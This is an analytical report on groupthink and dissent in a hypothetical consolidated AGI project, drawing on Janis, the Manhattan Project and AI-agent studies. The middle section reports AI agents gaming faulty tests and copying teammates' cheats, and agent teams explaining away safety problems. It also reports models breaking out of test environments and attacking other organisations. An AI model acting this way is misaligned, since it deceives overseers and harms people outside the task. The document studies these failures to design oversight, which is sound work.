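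The gain would last only if the project kept those methods separate. Once everyone used the same tools and tests, all the correlations might rise to 0.5, and the panel would again be equivalent to two independent judges. Vetting would narrow the range of views further, because a classified project might exclude foreign researchers and people who had publicly criticised its aims. Competing companies can also get some of the benefit without merging. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for signs of misalignment, although neither let the other examine its most secret systems.

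Former rivals would probably not form a close group at first. They might distrust one another's results and compete for the director's favour, which would expose some errors and cause others. Secrecy, hard work and pride in a historic task could draw them together over the following years. Mullen's evidence suggests that this kind of attachment would be less dangerous than friendship, but by then the researchers would have lost some of the differences that made the merger useful.

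### AI staff that make the same mistakes

A consolidated project would also use large numbers of AI systems to write code, run experiments and check one another's work. Many would be copies of the same model, and so as similar to one another as members of a staff could be.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent AI models are as judges. Nine models from seven families (each one developer's line of models) judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, making the panel equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. The best single model was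 almost exactly as accurate as the panel.

Ten people judging the same kinds of sentences were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. This comparison favours the people, because Kohli defined the right answer as what most people said, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. But on another test with clear answers, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step about the sentences made their errors more alike.

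Other measurements vary but lead to similar conclusions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the style of instructions or the training run did not remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 judges were worth about 2.6, though the panel still outperformed every individual judge. *RoPoLL* (2026) gives even lower limits, of 1.4 to 2.0 judges, but these come from correlations between judges' scores, not their errors. Good judges give similar scores partly because they are right, so these limits are probably too low.

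The studies disagree about how much a project would gain by using models from several developers. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so using different families would raise the maximum value of a panel from about 1.9 independent judges to 2.9. In Kohli's panel the correlations were closer, about 0.44 and 0.39, and the three most similar pairs were each made up of models from different families. A merged project should probably keep several families of models, but it should not expect them to replace outside reviewers.

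Suppose 1,000 copies of an earlier model review the project's newest system and unanimously call it safe. If the correlation of their errors is 0.53, their vote provides less evidence than the votes of two independent reviewers. The real correlation could be higher, since the studies tested ordinary language tasks, not deception detection. The earlier model may also have learned from much of the same data and by similar methods as the new system, so it could miss faults they share.

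### How AI agents influence one another

AI models can also adapt their answers to what people and other models say. Developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. If the instructions to every AI reviewer in an AGI project mentioned that the director thought the newest system was safe, thousands of reviews might lean toward that view at once.

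Discussion among the models does not reliably correct this. *POIROT* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that models that debate do not consistently do better than models whose answers are collected separately and combined. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of one model that debated without guidance did worse than copies that corrected their own work alone. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) found that debate helped less when agents kept their disagreements to themselves.

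But a model may change its answer after reading another's without conforming, either because it was unsure or because the other model gave it a good reason. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) therefore counted a change as strict conformity only if the model had kept its original answer when asked to reconsider it alone. This method can still mistake random variation for influence, because the researchers asked each model to reconsider only once.

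In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads among AI agents, using 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test. They could pass the test only by breaking their instructions, but could instead report the fault. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Among agents in a team, 94 per cent cheated when a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent when it showed only honest work.

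Vaid considered two explanations. The accepted cheat may have acted as permission, or it may have shown the agents a method they would not have worked out alone. The results support both. When lone agents read a sentence saying that the system accepts work that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without being shown a method, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. But when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated, so rejecting bad work was not enough if other agents could still read it.

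In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' work, a single planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over the next three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. In teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 after one warning and to two after a second. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and in one experiment 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. This resembles a subordinate objecting to a plan after a leader has already approved it.

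Cheating might not spread this way in every project. When the agents in the networks moved on to another problem, none of them cheated. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If other models can learn to behave the same way, the choice of model may matter more than how the agents are organised. If a project relied on one model, that model's resistance to cheating, or lack of it, would affect the whole project.

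Teams of agents can also neglect safety without copying anything. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all copies of one Anthropic model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but they could not do both.

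The teams' programs put less weight on safety than programs built by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower. With Opus 4.1, a less capable model, it was about 5 points lower. The gap did not always grow with capability, however. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model. Tests of a model working alone would not have predicted these results.

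Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents that wrote only one part of the program were less likely to check whether the whole was safe. When they did notice a problem, they more often ignored it or explained it away. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead, an agent with the authority to change any part of the program. Group chats and peer review among the agents did not reliably help.

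A human project with many separate teams could fail in the same way. Its leaders might believe that the teams had checked the whole system when each had checked only its own component. But this is nearly the opposite of what Janis described, because the members feel too little responsibility for the group's decision rather than caring too much about its unity.

### Whether "groupthink" is the right word

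*The Cost of Consensus* uses the word "groupthink" for what happens when copies of a model debate. The copies agree too readily, and their agreement looks like confirmation. But Janis used the word for people who suppress their doubts to protect a group they value belonging to, and no experiment described here shows that AI agents have such an attachment.

Vaid's evidence of social influence is mixed. All 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, compared with 72 of 84 when the same cheat was presented as their own earlier attempt. But when lone agents saw a short piece of cheating code, telling them it came from a teammate whose work the system had accepted made no difference. "Conformity" is a better term for changing an answer because of what others have said, and "correlated error" for making the same mistake independently.

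Conformity and shared errors need different remedies. A project can easily protect AI agents from conformity by giving the same question to a fresh copy that has not seen the other answers and does not know what the director hopes to hear. Human staff cannot forget what their director has said. But isolating the copies will not remove the errors they share because of their common training. A copy instructed to argue that the system is unsafe may be useful, but it could overlook the same fault as the copies defending it.

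Groupthink in Janis's sense could still affect the people who read the AI reviews. If a thousand reviews agree with the director, a leader with doubts may feel more alone than if five colleagues had agreed, even though the thousand reviews might contain less independent evidence than the five opinions would. The project could therefore create a false impression of unanimity without silencing anyone.

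### Scores for cohesion and homogeneity

| Case | Cohesion | Homogeneity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret national project | Partly met | Met | Former rivals and officials would start as near-strangers, but vetting and a belief in the race would select similar people |
| Checked national project | Partly met | Partly met | Board members would not work together every day, but would come from a small field |
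| Coalition project | Partly met | Partly met | Other governments' representatives would bring different interests, but American officials could decide alone on training |
| Separate companies | Met | Partly met | Many leaders have worked together for years, but some companies have a wider mix of people and aims than others |

The secret project's cohesion score could rise to "met" within a few years, as its leaders grew proud of the work and attached to one another. Its homogeneity score depends on the assumption that people who doubted the need to race would refuse to join or fail to get a senior post. A director could reduce homogeneity by appointing known sceptics, provided they had real authority and did not end up like Moyers.

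The checked project's board could have at most three members from one party, but this rule would not ensure varied technical opinions. Five experts on catastrophic AI risk might all know one another and rely on the same research. Their shared errors might make them too cautious rather than too bold. That would be safer, but they could still look for the wrong danger.

The scores apply to the human groups that make the decisions. If any of these groups relied heavily on one family of AI models, the advice it received would be more uniform. Separate companies have some protection because they use different models, but this protection seems limited because models from different families make similar errors.

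## Decision procedures and protection for dissent

Of the conditions on Janis's list, a lack of methodical procedures is the one that designers of an AGI project can change most directly, because a government can write rules for how the project makes decisions. It cannot remove the existing ties between the project's leaders, and it has little control over how threatening China looks.

Rules make it easier to object. A member who speaks up when a director asks for doubts is choosing to hold up their colleagues, but if the agenda requires every member to describe the worst evidence they have seen, speaking up is part of the job. Rules can also keep a group looking for alternatives after it has found a plan it likes. Most case studies that compared conditions linked missing procedures to bad decisions, but experimental support for this link is weaker.

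### Experiments on procedures and accountability

In Courtright's 1978 experiment on student recruitment, orders to limit discussion reduced disagreement in cohesive groups but did not make their solutions worse. The five people who rated the solutions agreed only moderately with one another, so they might have missed a small difference.

In 1984 Callaway and Esser asked 32 groups to rank items saved from a burning ship by their value for survival, and gave only some of the groups decision procedures. Their first analysis found that the procedures made no difference. When they re-sorted the groups by how close the members said they felt, the closest groups without procedures had disagreed least and made the worst decisions. Janis would have predicted this, but it appeared only in the second analysis. In a 1985 experiment with the same task, procedures made groups slower and changed nothing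 else. Ranking a fixed list may be a poor test, since a rule about finding more options can't help when the options are already set.

A 1993 experiment by Kameda and Sugimori compared voting rules, though it was not designed to test groupthink. Groups that had to be unanimous made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority. Esser counts three of these four experiments as some support for Janis, which seems generous.

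Making members answer for a decision looks more promising. In 1991 Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld had groups of students play prison administrators making three decisions about problems arising from a riot. Some groups expected to be accountable as individuals, some as a group, and some not at all. The accountable groups, especially those with individual accountability, found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly, took fewer risks and made better decisions. Only one rater judged the quality of the decisions, so that result is the least secure. A 1992 follow-up, in which 44 groups ranked applicants to a business school, had less clear results. Among men, the accountable groups shared influence more evenly, but among women, the groups with no accountability did.

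It probably matters a great deal whom the members answer to. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who reviewed the wider research on accountability in 1999, concluded that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who know what their audience wants tend to drift towards it. If a President had promised to win the race to AGI, the project's officials would know what the President wanted to hear. It would be better for each official to write down, before the meeting, how likely they think the system is to be safe, and to give this estimate to an inspector who has expressed no view.

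### The DeLorean jury

Neck and Moorhead thought that methodical procedures had protected the DeLorean jury from groupthink. But the jury also lacked a domineering leader, so the case cannot show which of the two protected it. The lack of such a leader may have allowed the methodical procedures, since a domineering foreman could have cut an orderly review short.

In a criminal trial, the judge decides what evidence the jury may hear and instructs it to acquit unless the prosecution proves its case. The jurors and their foreman cannot change these rules, even to reach a verdict faster. An AGI project could put the same burden on its developers by treating a system as unsafe until they have shown that it is safe. However, jurors are supposed to have no stake in the verdict, whereas the careers of the project's leaders might depend on the system being found safe.

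### Janis's nine remedies

Janis recommended nine ways to prevent groupthink, which Rose lists. Most of them would be possible in a classified project.

| Janis's advice | In a classified project |
|---|---|
| Every member should evaluate the plan critically, and the leader should welcome criticism | Possible |
| The leader should not state a preference at the start | Possible, though staff may already know it |
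| Several groups with different leaders should work on the same question | Possible, but takes scarce staff |
| The group should sometimes split into subgroups to assess proposals | Possible |
| Members should discuss the options with trusted associates outside the group | Illegal unless the associates have clearance |
| Outside experts should come in to challenge the core members | Each expert needs clearance |
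| Every meeting should have at least one devil's advocate | Possible |
| In a conflict, the group should spend extra time on its rival's warning signals and intentions | Possible, with help from intelligence agencies |
| The group should reconsider at a "second chance" meeting before announcing its decision | Possible, but with no announcement there is no natural date for it |

Secrecy seriously obstructs only two of Janis's nine recommendations for preventing groupthink. But all nine depend on a leader who wants to use them, and the leaders who most need them may be the least interested in doing so.

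### The Cuban missile crisis

Janis's main example of a group avoiding groupthink was the Cuban missile crisis. On 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. For the next 13 days he relied on a group of advisers known as the ExComm, several of whom had also advised him on the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy stayed away from some of the meetings so that the others would speak freely. The advisers split into groups that wrote papers arguing for either an air strike or a blockade, and then criticised each other's work. Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, the President's speechwriter, had the job of challenging everybody.

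The group worked in secret for the first week, so secrecy does not always prevent good procedure. But Janis drew on this episode when he wrote his advice, so it cannot be used to test that advice.

Kennedy's secret recordings support McCauley's objection that the careful work began only after the group had settled on a military response. On the first day, Kennedy was already saying that the United States would at least destroy the missiles in Cuba from the air. When Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, suggested offering to remove American missiles from Turkey, other advisers attacked the idea. Kennedy later secretly promised to remove them, which helped end the crisis.

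However, quick agreement does not prove groupthink. Kennedy had warned publicly in September that he would not accept such missiles in Cuba, so politics had narrowed the choice before the group met. Whether groupthink or politics explains the agreement, the group did not apply its good procedures to its first decision. An AGI project could similarly agree in five minutes to do another training run, then spend weeks comparing safeguards for it.

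### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Researchers have tested the devil's advocate more than Janis's other remedies. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared people who sincerely held a minority view with people assigned to argue for one. Groups that faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. A devil's advocate who was known to agree with the assigned position was still less effective than a sincere dissenter. In some groups, the devil's advocate led members to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

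A group can tell that a devil's advocate is playing a role and risks nothing by objecting. Members may listen politely and leave feeling that they have considered the other side. Johnson's advisers were probably reassured in the same way by Bill Moyers, whose doubts were sincere but had become a familiar part of their meetings.

A devil's advocate still seems better than no critic. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and two colleagues, groups that used one made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although members of the consensus groups were happier with the process.

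If Nemeth is right, the most useful dissent comes from people who really doubt that the system is safe, and a project can't produce it by scheduling time for dissent. It has to employ such people and make sure they can voice their doubts without losing their jobs.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposed rules that would do some of this. She was writing about catastrophic risk rather than group psychology, so the last column of the table is an inference from her descriptions.

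| Safety feature | What it would do | Condition or symptom it would counter |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Requires regular reports on dangerous capabilities, and sets up emergency and dissent channels | Insulation, mindguards and self-censorship |
| Pause protocols | Let staff or the President halt training, and require a safety case at each checkpoint | Lack of methodical procedures and pressure on dissenters |
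| Board oversight | Gives independent experts the legal power to refuse permission | Directive leadership |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Has one team look for holes in the safety work and another estimate the chance of catastrophe | Illusion of invulnerability and collective rationalisation |
| Geopolitics division | Tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises | External threat |
| Verification project | Develops ways to check that countries are keeping to a treaty on AI | External threat |
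| Automated research plan | Limits how much authority AI systems get and how far they may speed up research | Lack of methodical procedures |

Some of these features separate jobs. The geopolitics division would have no part in building AGI, because builders have a reason to exaggerate a rival's progress. This separation might have helped with the missile gap, when the Air Force had an interest in high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The division would also write plans for events such as an American pause or the theft of the model weights, which would supply the contingency plans that Janis found missing. The people who estimate the chance of catastrophe would also be separate from those who decide what to do about it.

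The verification project would make waiting a more realistic option, because each country could check that the other had stopped.

The limit on speed is meant to keep leaders from having to approve work that nobody has read. Hastings-Woodhouse reckons that if AI systems made research 30 times faster, people might have to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it.

None of the seven features does much to reduce cohesion or homogeneity. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each approach to alignment its own team, which would vary the project's methods, but the teams' members would still come from the same small field.

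### A dissent channel with a surrogate

Several government agencies let employees formally disagree with a policy. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguished channels that only report a disagreement to leaders, who don't have to do much about it, from channels that try to resolve it. She wanted the AGI project to have the second kind, and gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example. A panel of three people there, ideally specialists from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the objection, and the employee can appeal.

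The objector could also stay anonymous and have a surrogate argue the case, which would directly address self-censorship. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that fear of retaliation has often stopped people from using dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies forbid it.

Compartments would weaken the anonymity. If only six people know about a test result, an objection based on it can be traced to those six. But compartments also give the surrogate a second use, which Hastings-Woodhouse does not discuss. A surrogate with clearance for the whole project could connect warnings from separate teams when each warning looks minor on its own.

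### Staff power to pause

A dissent panel is too slow for a system that seems to be escaping its controls. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run by contacting a single designated senior person, who would have to carry out the order. Senior staff would take turns in this role, and whoever was on duty would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever ordered the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour. If the concern seemed credible, it would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would make the final decision.

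A doubter normally has to persuade the group before anything changes, but here the run stops first and the group then has to decide to restart it. Toyota similarly lets any production-line worker stop the line, and airlines train junior crew members to challenge their captains.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepted that a saboteur could abuse the power to pause a run, and suggested requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour. With that limit, false alarms should take up little training time. Suppose 500 people could stop a run and each did so mistakenly once every 100 months. That would mean about five false alarms a month, which at an hour each would take up about 0.7 per cent of the training time. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a run restarts easily.

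The comparison with Toyota is less reassuring about whether researchers would use their power to stop the run. A worker on an assembly line can often see the fault, whereas an AI researcher may have only an odd chart and a suspicion. Researchers cannot stop the run anonymously, so after two false alarms they might hesitate to do it a third time. Drills would help by making it normal to stop the run.

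### A board that can refuse

The board's power to refuse is the most important safeguard against a directive leader. Of its closest models, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, makes recommendations that the department must answer but can reject, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted binding power and the same access to data centres, information and staff as the contractors working there.

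Her supermajority rule for the riskiest steps also avoids some of the problems with unanimity. When a decision needs every vote, the others have a reason to pressure the last holdout. On a board of five that needs four votes, a lone objector can be outvoted, so they face less pressure. Two objectors can stop the project, and they could support each other. They might still face intense pressure from the White House, which the members could reduce by voting secretly and before they discuss the case.

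### The record of dissent at AI companies

AI companies have less formal arrangements, and a recent case at OpenAI shows how these can fail. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Business Standard, September 2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and added no new security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

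These employees did not censor themselves, and no mindguard stopped their emails. They had a way to report a concern, but nobody outside the chain of command had the job of resolving it. A panel like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's might have made the executives defend their answer. However, the public heard about this warning only because it turned out to be right, and companies may receive many others that come to nothing.

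People who go public take larger risks. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million of his shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

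In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three allege that the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, and warn of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI denies this, saying that they broke its rules on sensitive information more than once. It said in an internal memo that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company calling the matter a "breach of trust".

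Balesni and Korbak both say that OpenAI objected to how they communicated with outside evaluators such as METR. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, but contact with such evaluators keeps a company from becoming insulated.

Dissent has sometimes had an effect. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive then called for the industry to slow down, that OpenAI's agreed, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September. Four days later, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that promised internal controls,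 outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

Coxon's resignation was only one cause, since the companies were also disclosing break-ins by their AI agents that month. Still, the companies changed course after staff and outsiders argued in public. In a secret project, Coxon could not have told anyone why he resigned.

### What the law protects

No general American law protects people who report dangers from AI. Laws for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and building a dangerous system is often legal. California's SB 53 covers AI safety, but Sayidali and colleagues note that it protects only warnings about a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed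 who qualifies for protection.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would give nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors. Neither was law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. Even some advocates of regulation rank the issue below others. In a letter to the Senate that September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act, but left whistleblower protection out of their minimum demands.

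A government project might give its staff more legal protection when they report dangers. Federal employees are already protected when they report a substantial and specific danger, and many contractors have been since 2013. Hastings-Woodhouse warned that such a danger might be hard to prove for AI, where experts disagree about how large the risks are. She suggested protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She also noted that nobody has tested whether the existing laws cover people who use a dissent channel.

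The improvement could disappear if the project belonged to an intelligence agency. The main federal whistleblower law excludes the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA. Their staff have weaker protections and may take classified concerns only to approved officials, such as inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. Wagner (2026), in *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*, reported that an inspector general had found that the NSA's secrecy agreements did not mention whistleblower rights, and that the administration was considering a standard agreement for the whole government. A researcher who has signed an agreement that omits these rights could easily conclude that reporting a danger to Congress is a crime.

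### Whether the rules would survive a determined leader

A law can give a board the power to refuse, but Presidents can sometimes remove independent officials despite legal protections. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the required notice. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. That June he removed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the models for the AGI board. The Supreme Court also let him keep members of other independent agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals in court.

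The wording of the voting rule would therefore matter a great deal. Suppose two of the board's five members oppose a training run, and approval needs two-thirds of the members in office. With all five in office, approval takes four votes, so the three supporters cannot approve the run. If the President removes one of the objectors, approval takes only three votes, and the run goes ahead. If the law instead required four votes regardless of vacancies, the President would have to find a replacement who would vote yes and get the Senate to confirm them, which would take time and might start a public argument.

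Secrecy makes rules easier to ignore as well as to change. If the director of an open programme skipped a checkpoint, the board could complain to the press. In a classified project, the board might not find out, and if it did, it could tell only a few members of Congress. A physical control would be harder to skip. The board could hold a key that the data centre needed to begin a large run, much as the founders of MacAskill's coalition would share the keys to the model weights.

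Rules cannot stop a President who is willing to break the law and has staff who will help, but they can make the breach obvious to those staff. An engineer who might never contradict the director about a system's safety could still refuse to start a run that the board had forbidden, because the engineer would only have to read the board's vote to know that the run was not allowed.

### Scores for lack of methodical procedures

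| Case | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secret national project | Met | Any procedures would be the leaders' own, and they could waive them in a hurry |
| Checked national project | Not met | The law would require safety cases, checkpoints and a supermajority vote |
| Coalition project | Partly met | Formal voting rules cover deployment, but American votes alone can continue training |
| Separate companies | Partly met | Companies have written safety rules, but each can rewrite its own |

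The secret project scores poorly because most government procedures govern spending, security and schedules. A project could follow them all without anybody having to make the case against the next training run. This is also the easiest of its scores to improve, since a director could adopt most of Janis's remedies in an afternoon, but a successor could drop them just as quickly.

The checked project's score is the most vulnerable to a President who sets out to weaken the rules. It would fall to "partly met" if board members could lose their seats for voting no.

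Companies differ widely. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its own safeguards if a less careful competitor was overtaking it, and OpenAI's executives put the release schedule ahead of their employees' warnings. The September accord could raise standards if the auditors and the committee get real access, but it is voluntary, so a company that lost patience with it could leave.

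## The Manhattan Project measured against the same conditions

Advocates of a consolidated AGI project cite the Manhattan Project more often than any other precedent, mainly because it worked. The American government set it up in 1942, spent about $2 billion on it and tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, ran the project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The project was secret and began as a race against a feared enemy, so it is also the closest real example of what a secret national AGI project would be.

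Two of the Manhattan Project's decisions resemble an AGI project's central decision. A small circle of physicists judged the technical question of whether a test explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, while President Truman and a committee of officials decided the political question of whether and how to use the bomb. A common reading, which needs qualifying on both points, is that the project corrected its errors on the technical question, where scientists argued freely, and failed on the political one, where officials shut out the critics.

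### Compartments and the colloquium

Groves kept the project strictly compartmentalised, but Oppenheimer persuaded him to make an exception at Los Alamos, where the scientific staff discussed the whole laboratory's problems at a weekly colloquium. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's associate director, still resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, largely over the security rules. The Military Policy Committee supervised Groves, and its *Minutes of Meetings* show that it discussed the resignation at the same meeting where it heard from reviewers who had examined whether Oppenheimer's programme was feasible.

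Compartmentalization nearly caused a disaster at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the plant's staff knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed. They did not know that a much smaller amount could start a chain reaction in water, because the Army had not told them how the bomb worked. Emilio Segrè, visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the danger in how they were handling uranium solutions. Oppenheimer then sent Feynman to explain it, and the managers redesigned the plant.

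Los Alamos dealt better with its worst surprise. In 1944 Segrè's group found that plutonium from the project's reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the gun-type bomb the laboratory had planned. Within weeks Oppenheimer dropped the plutonium gun and moved much of the staff to implosion, a method few had believed in when Seth Neddermeyer first pressed for it. Open discussion helped, but the measurement had already shown that the gun would not work with plutonium. Openness also helped Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union.

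### Could the test ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a group of theorists at Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing energy that would heat more air and burn the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who led the research. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a passage in which Compton later called this "the ultimate catastrophe". He wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the risk.

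Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Teller kept studying the problem with Emil Konopinski, and in 1946 they and Cloyd Marvin wrote the fullest surviving version of the argument. A fire can spread only if newly heated air produces energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the gains, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react almost every time they collide hard enough. They compared these gains with the main loss, radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it.

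The losses were always larger than the gains, though at a temperature of about 100 billion degrees they were only about 1.6 times the gains. But a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature, which would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material. The bomb in the 1945 test contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

This was a good check in several ways. The man who raised the alarm was free to pursue it, a colleague tried to prove him wrong, and the physicists chose assumptions that overstated the danger. They also got the right answer. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory showed that no bomb could ignite the Earth's atmosphere or oceans. Igniting the oceans would require about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

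The check also had weaknesses. Only people inside the project could examine it, and they wanted the bomb to work. Ellsberg found no evidence that they told the President or any other civilian leader about the question, whereas Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, recalled discussing it with Hitler. James Conant, one of the project's overseers, watched the test and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called for more work because their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

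A calculation can also be wrong. Toby Ord and two colleagues argued in 2010 that anyone estimating a tiny risk should include the chance that the argument is flawed:

total risk = P(sound) × risk if sound + P(flawed) × risk if flawed

Suppose the argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and a mistake would have meant a 1 in 100 chance of igniting the atmosphere. Even if the risk was zero when the argument was sound, the total risk would have been 1 in 100,000, which is small for a normal accident but very large for the end of the world. Los Alamos physicists did make a serious mistake in 1954, when they overlooked a reaction in lithium and the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the force they had predicted.

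The physicists therefore reached the right conclusion, but nobody can tell whether they would have stopped the test if the numbers had come out differently. An AGI project could copy their habit of exaggerating the danger, but not yet their proof, which relied on well-understood physics.

### After the fear of Germany

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by a committee of Chicago scientists, described fear of a German bomb as the main reason American scientists had started the work. The fear was mistaken. Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942 because Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years and the country needed its materials and workers elsewhere (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

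According to Byers (2002), *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, fear of a German bomb began to fade in 1943 as the war turned against Germany, and many of the scientists began to worry about the post-war world instead. Late in 1944, an Allied intelligence team found conclusive evidence that Germany had no bomb. Groves's biographer Robert S. Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, writes that Groves accepted this around the start of December and tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working.

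Only one scientist is known to have left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience before the bombing. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, said he resigned in December 1944 because he had learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He also recalled hearing Groves say that March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for another eight months after that remark, so the news about Germany is the more likely reason he left.

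His biographer Andrew Brown, whose account Wellerstein summarises, argues that Rotblat was also pushed out. Groves worried that French scientists on the project would take its secrets to a Communist colleague in Paris, and the British wanted to calm him by removing all non-British members from their team. Whatever the motives, Rotblat's departure changed nothing at Los Alamos. He agreed to let colleagues think he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, so they could not weigh his reason for leaving against their own reasons for staying.

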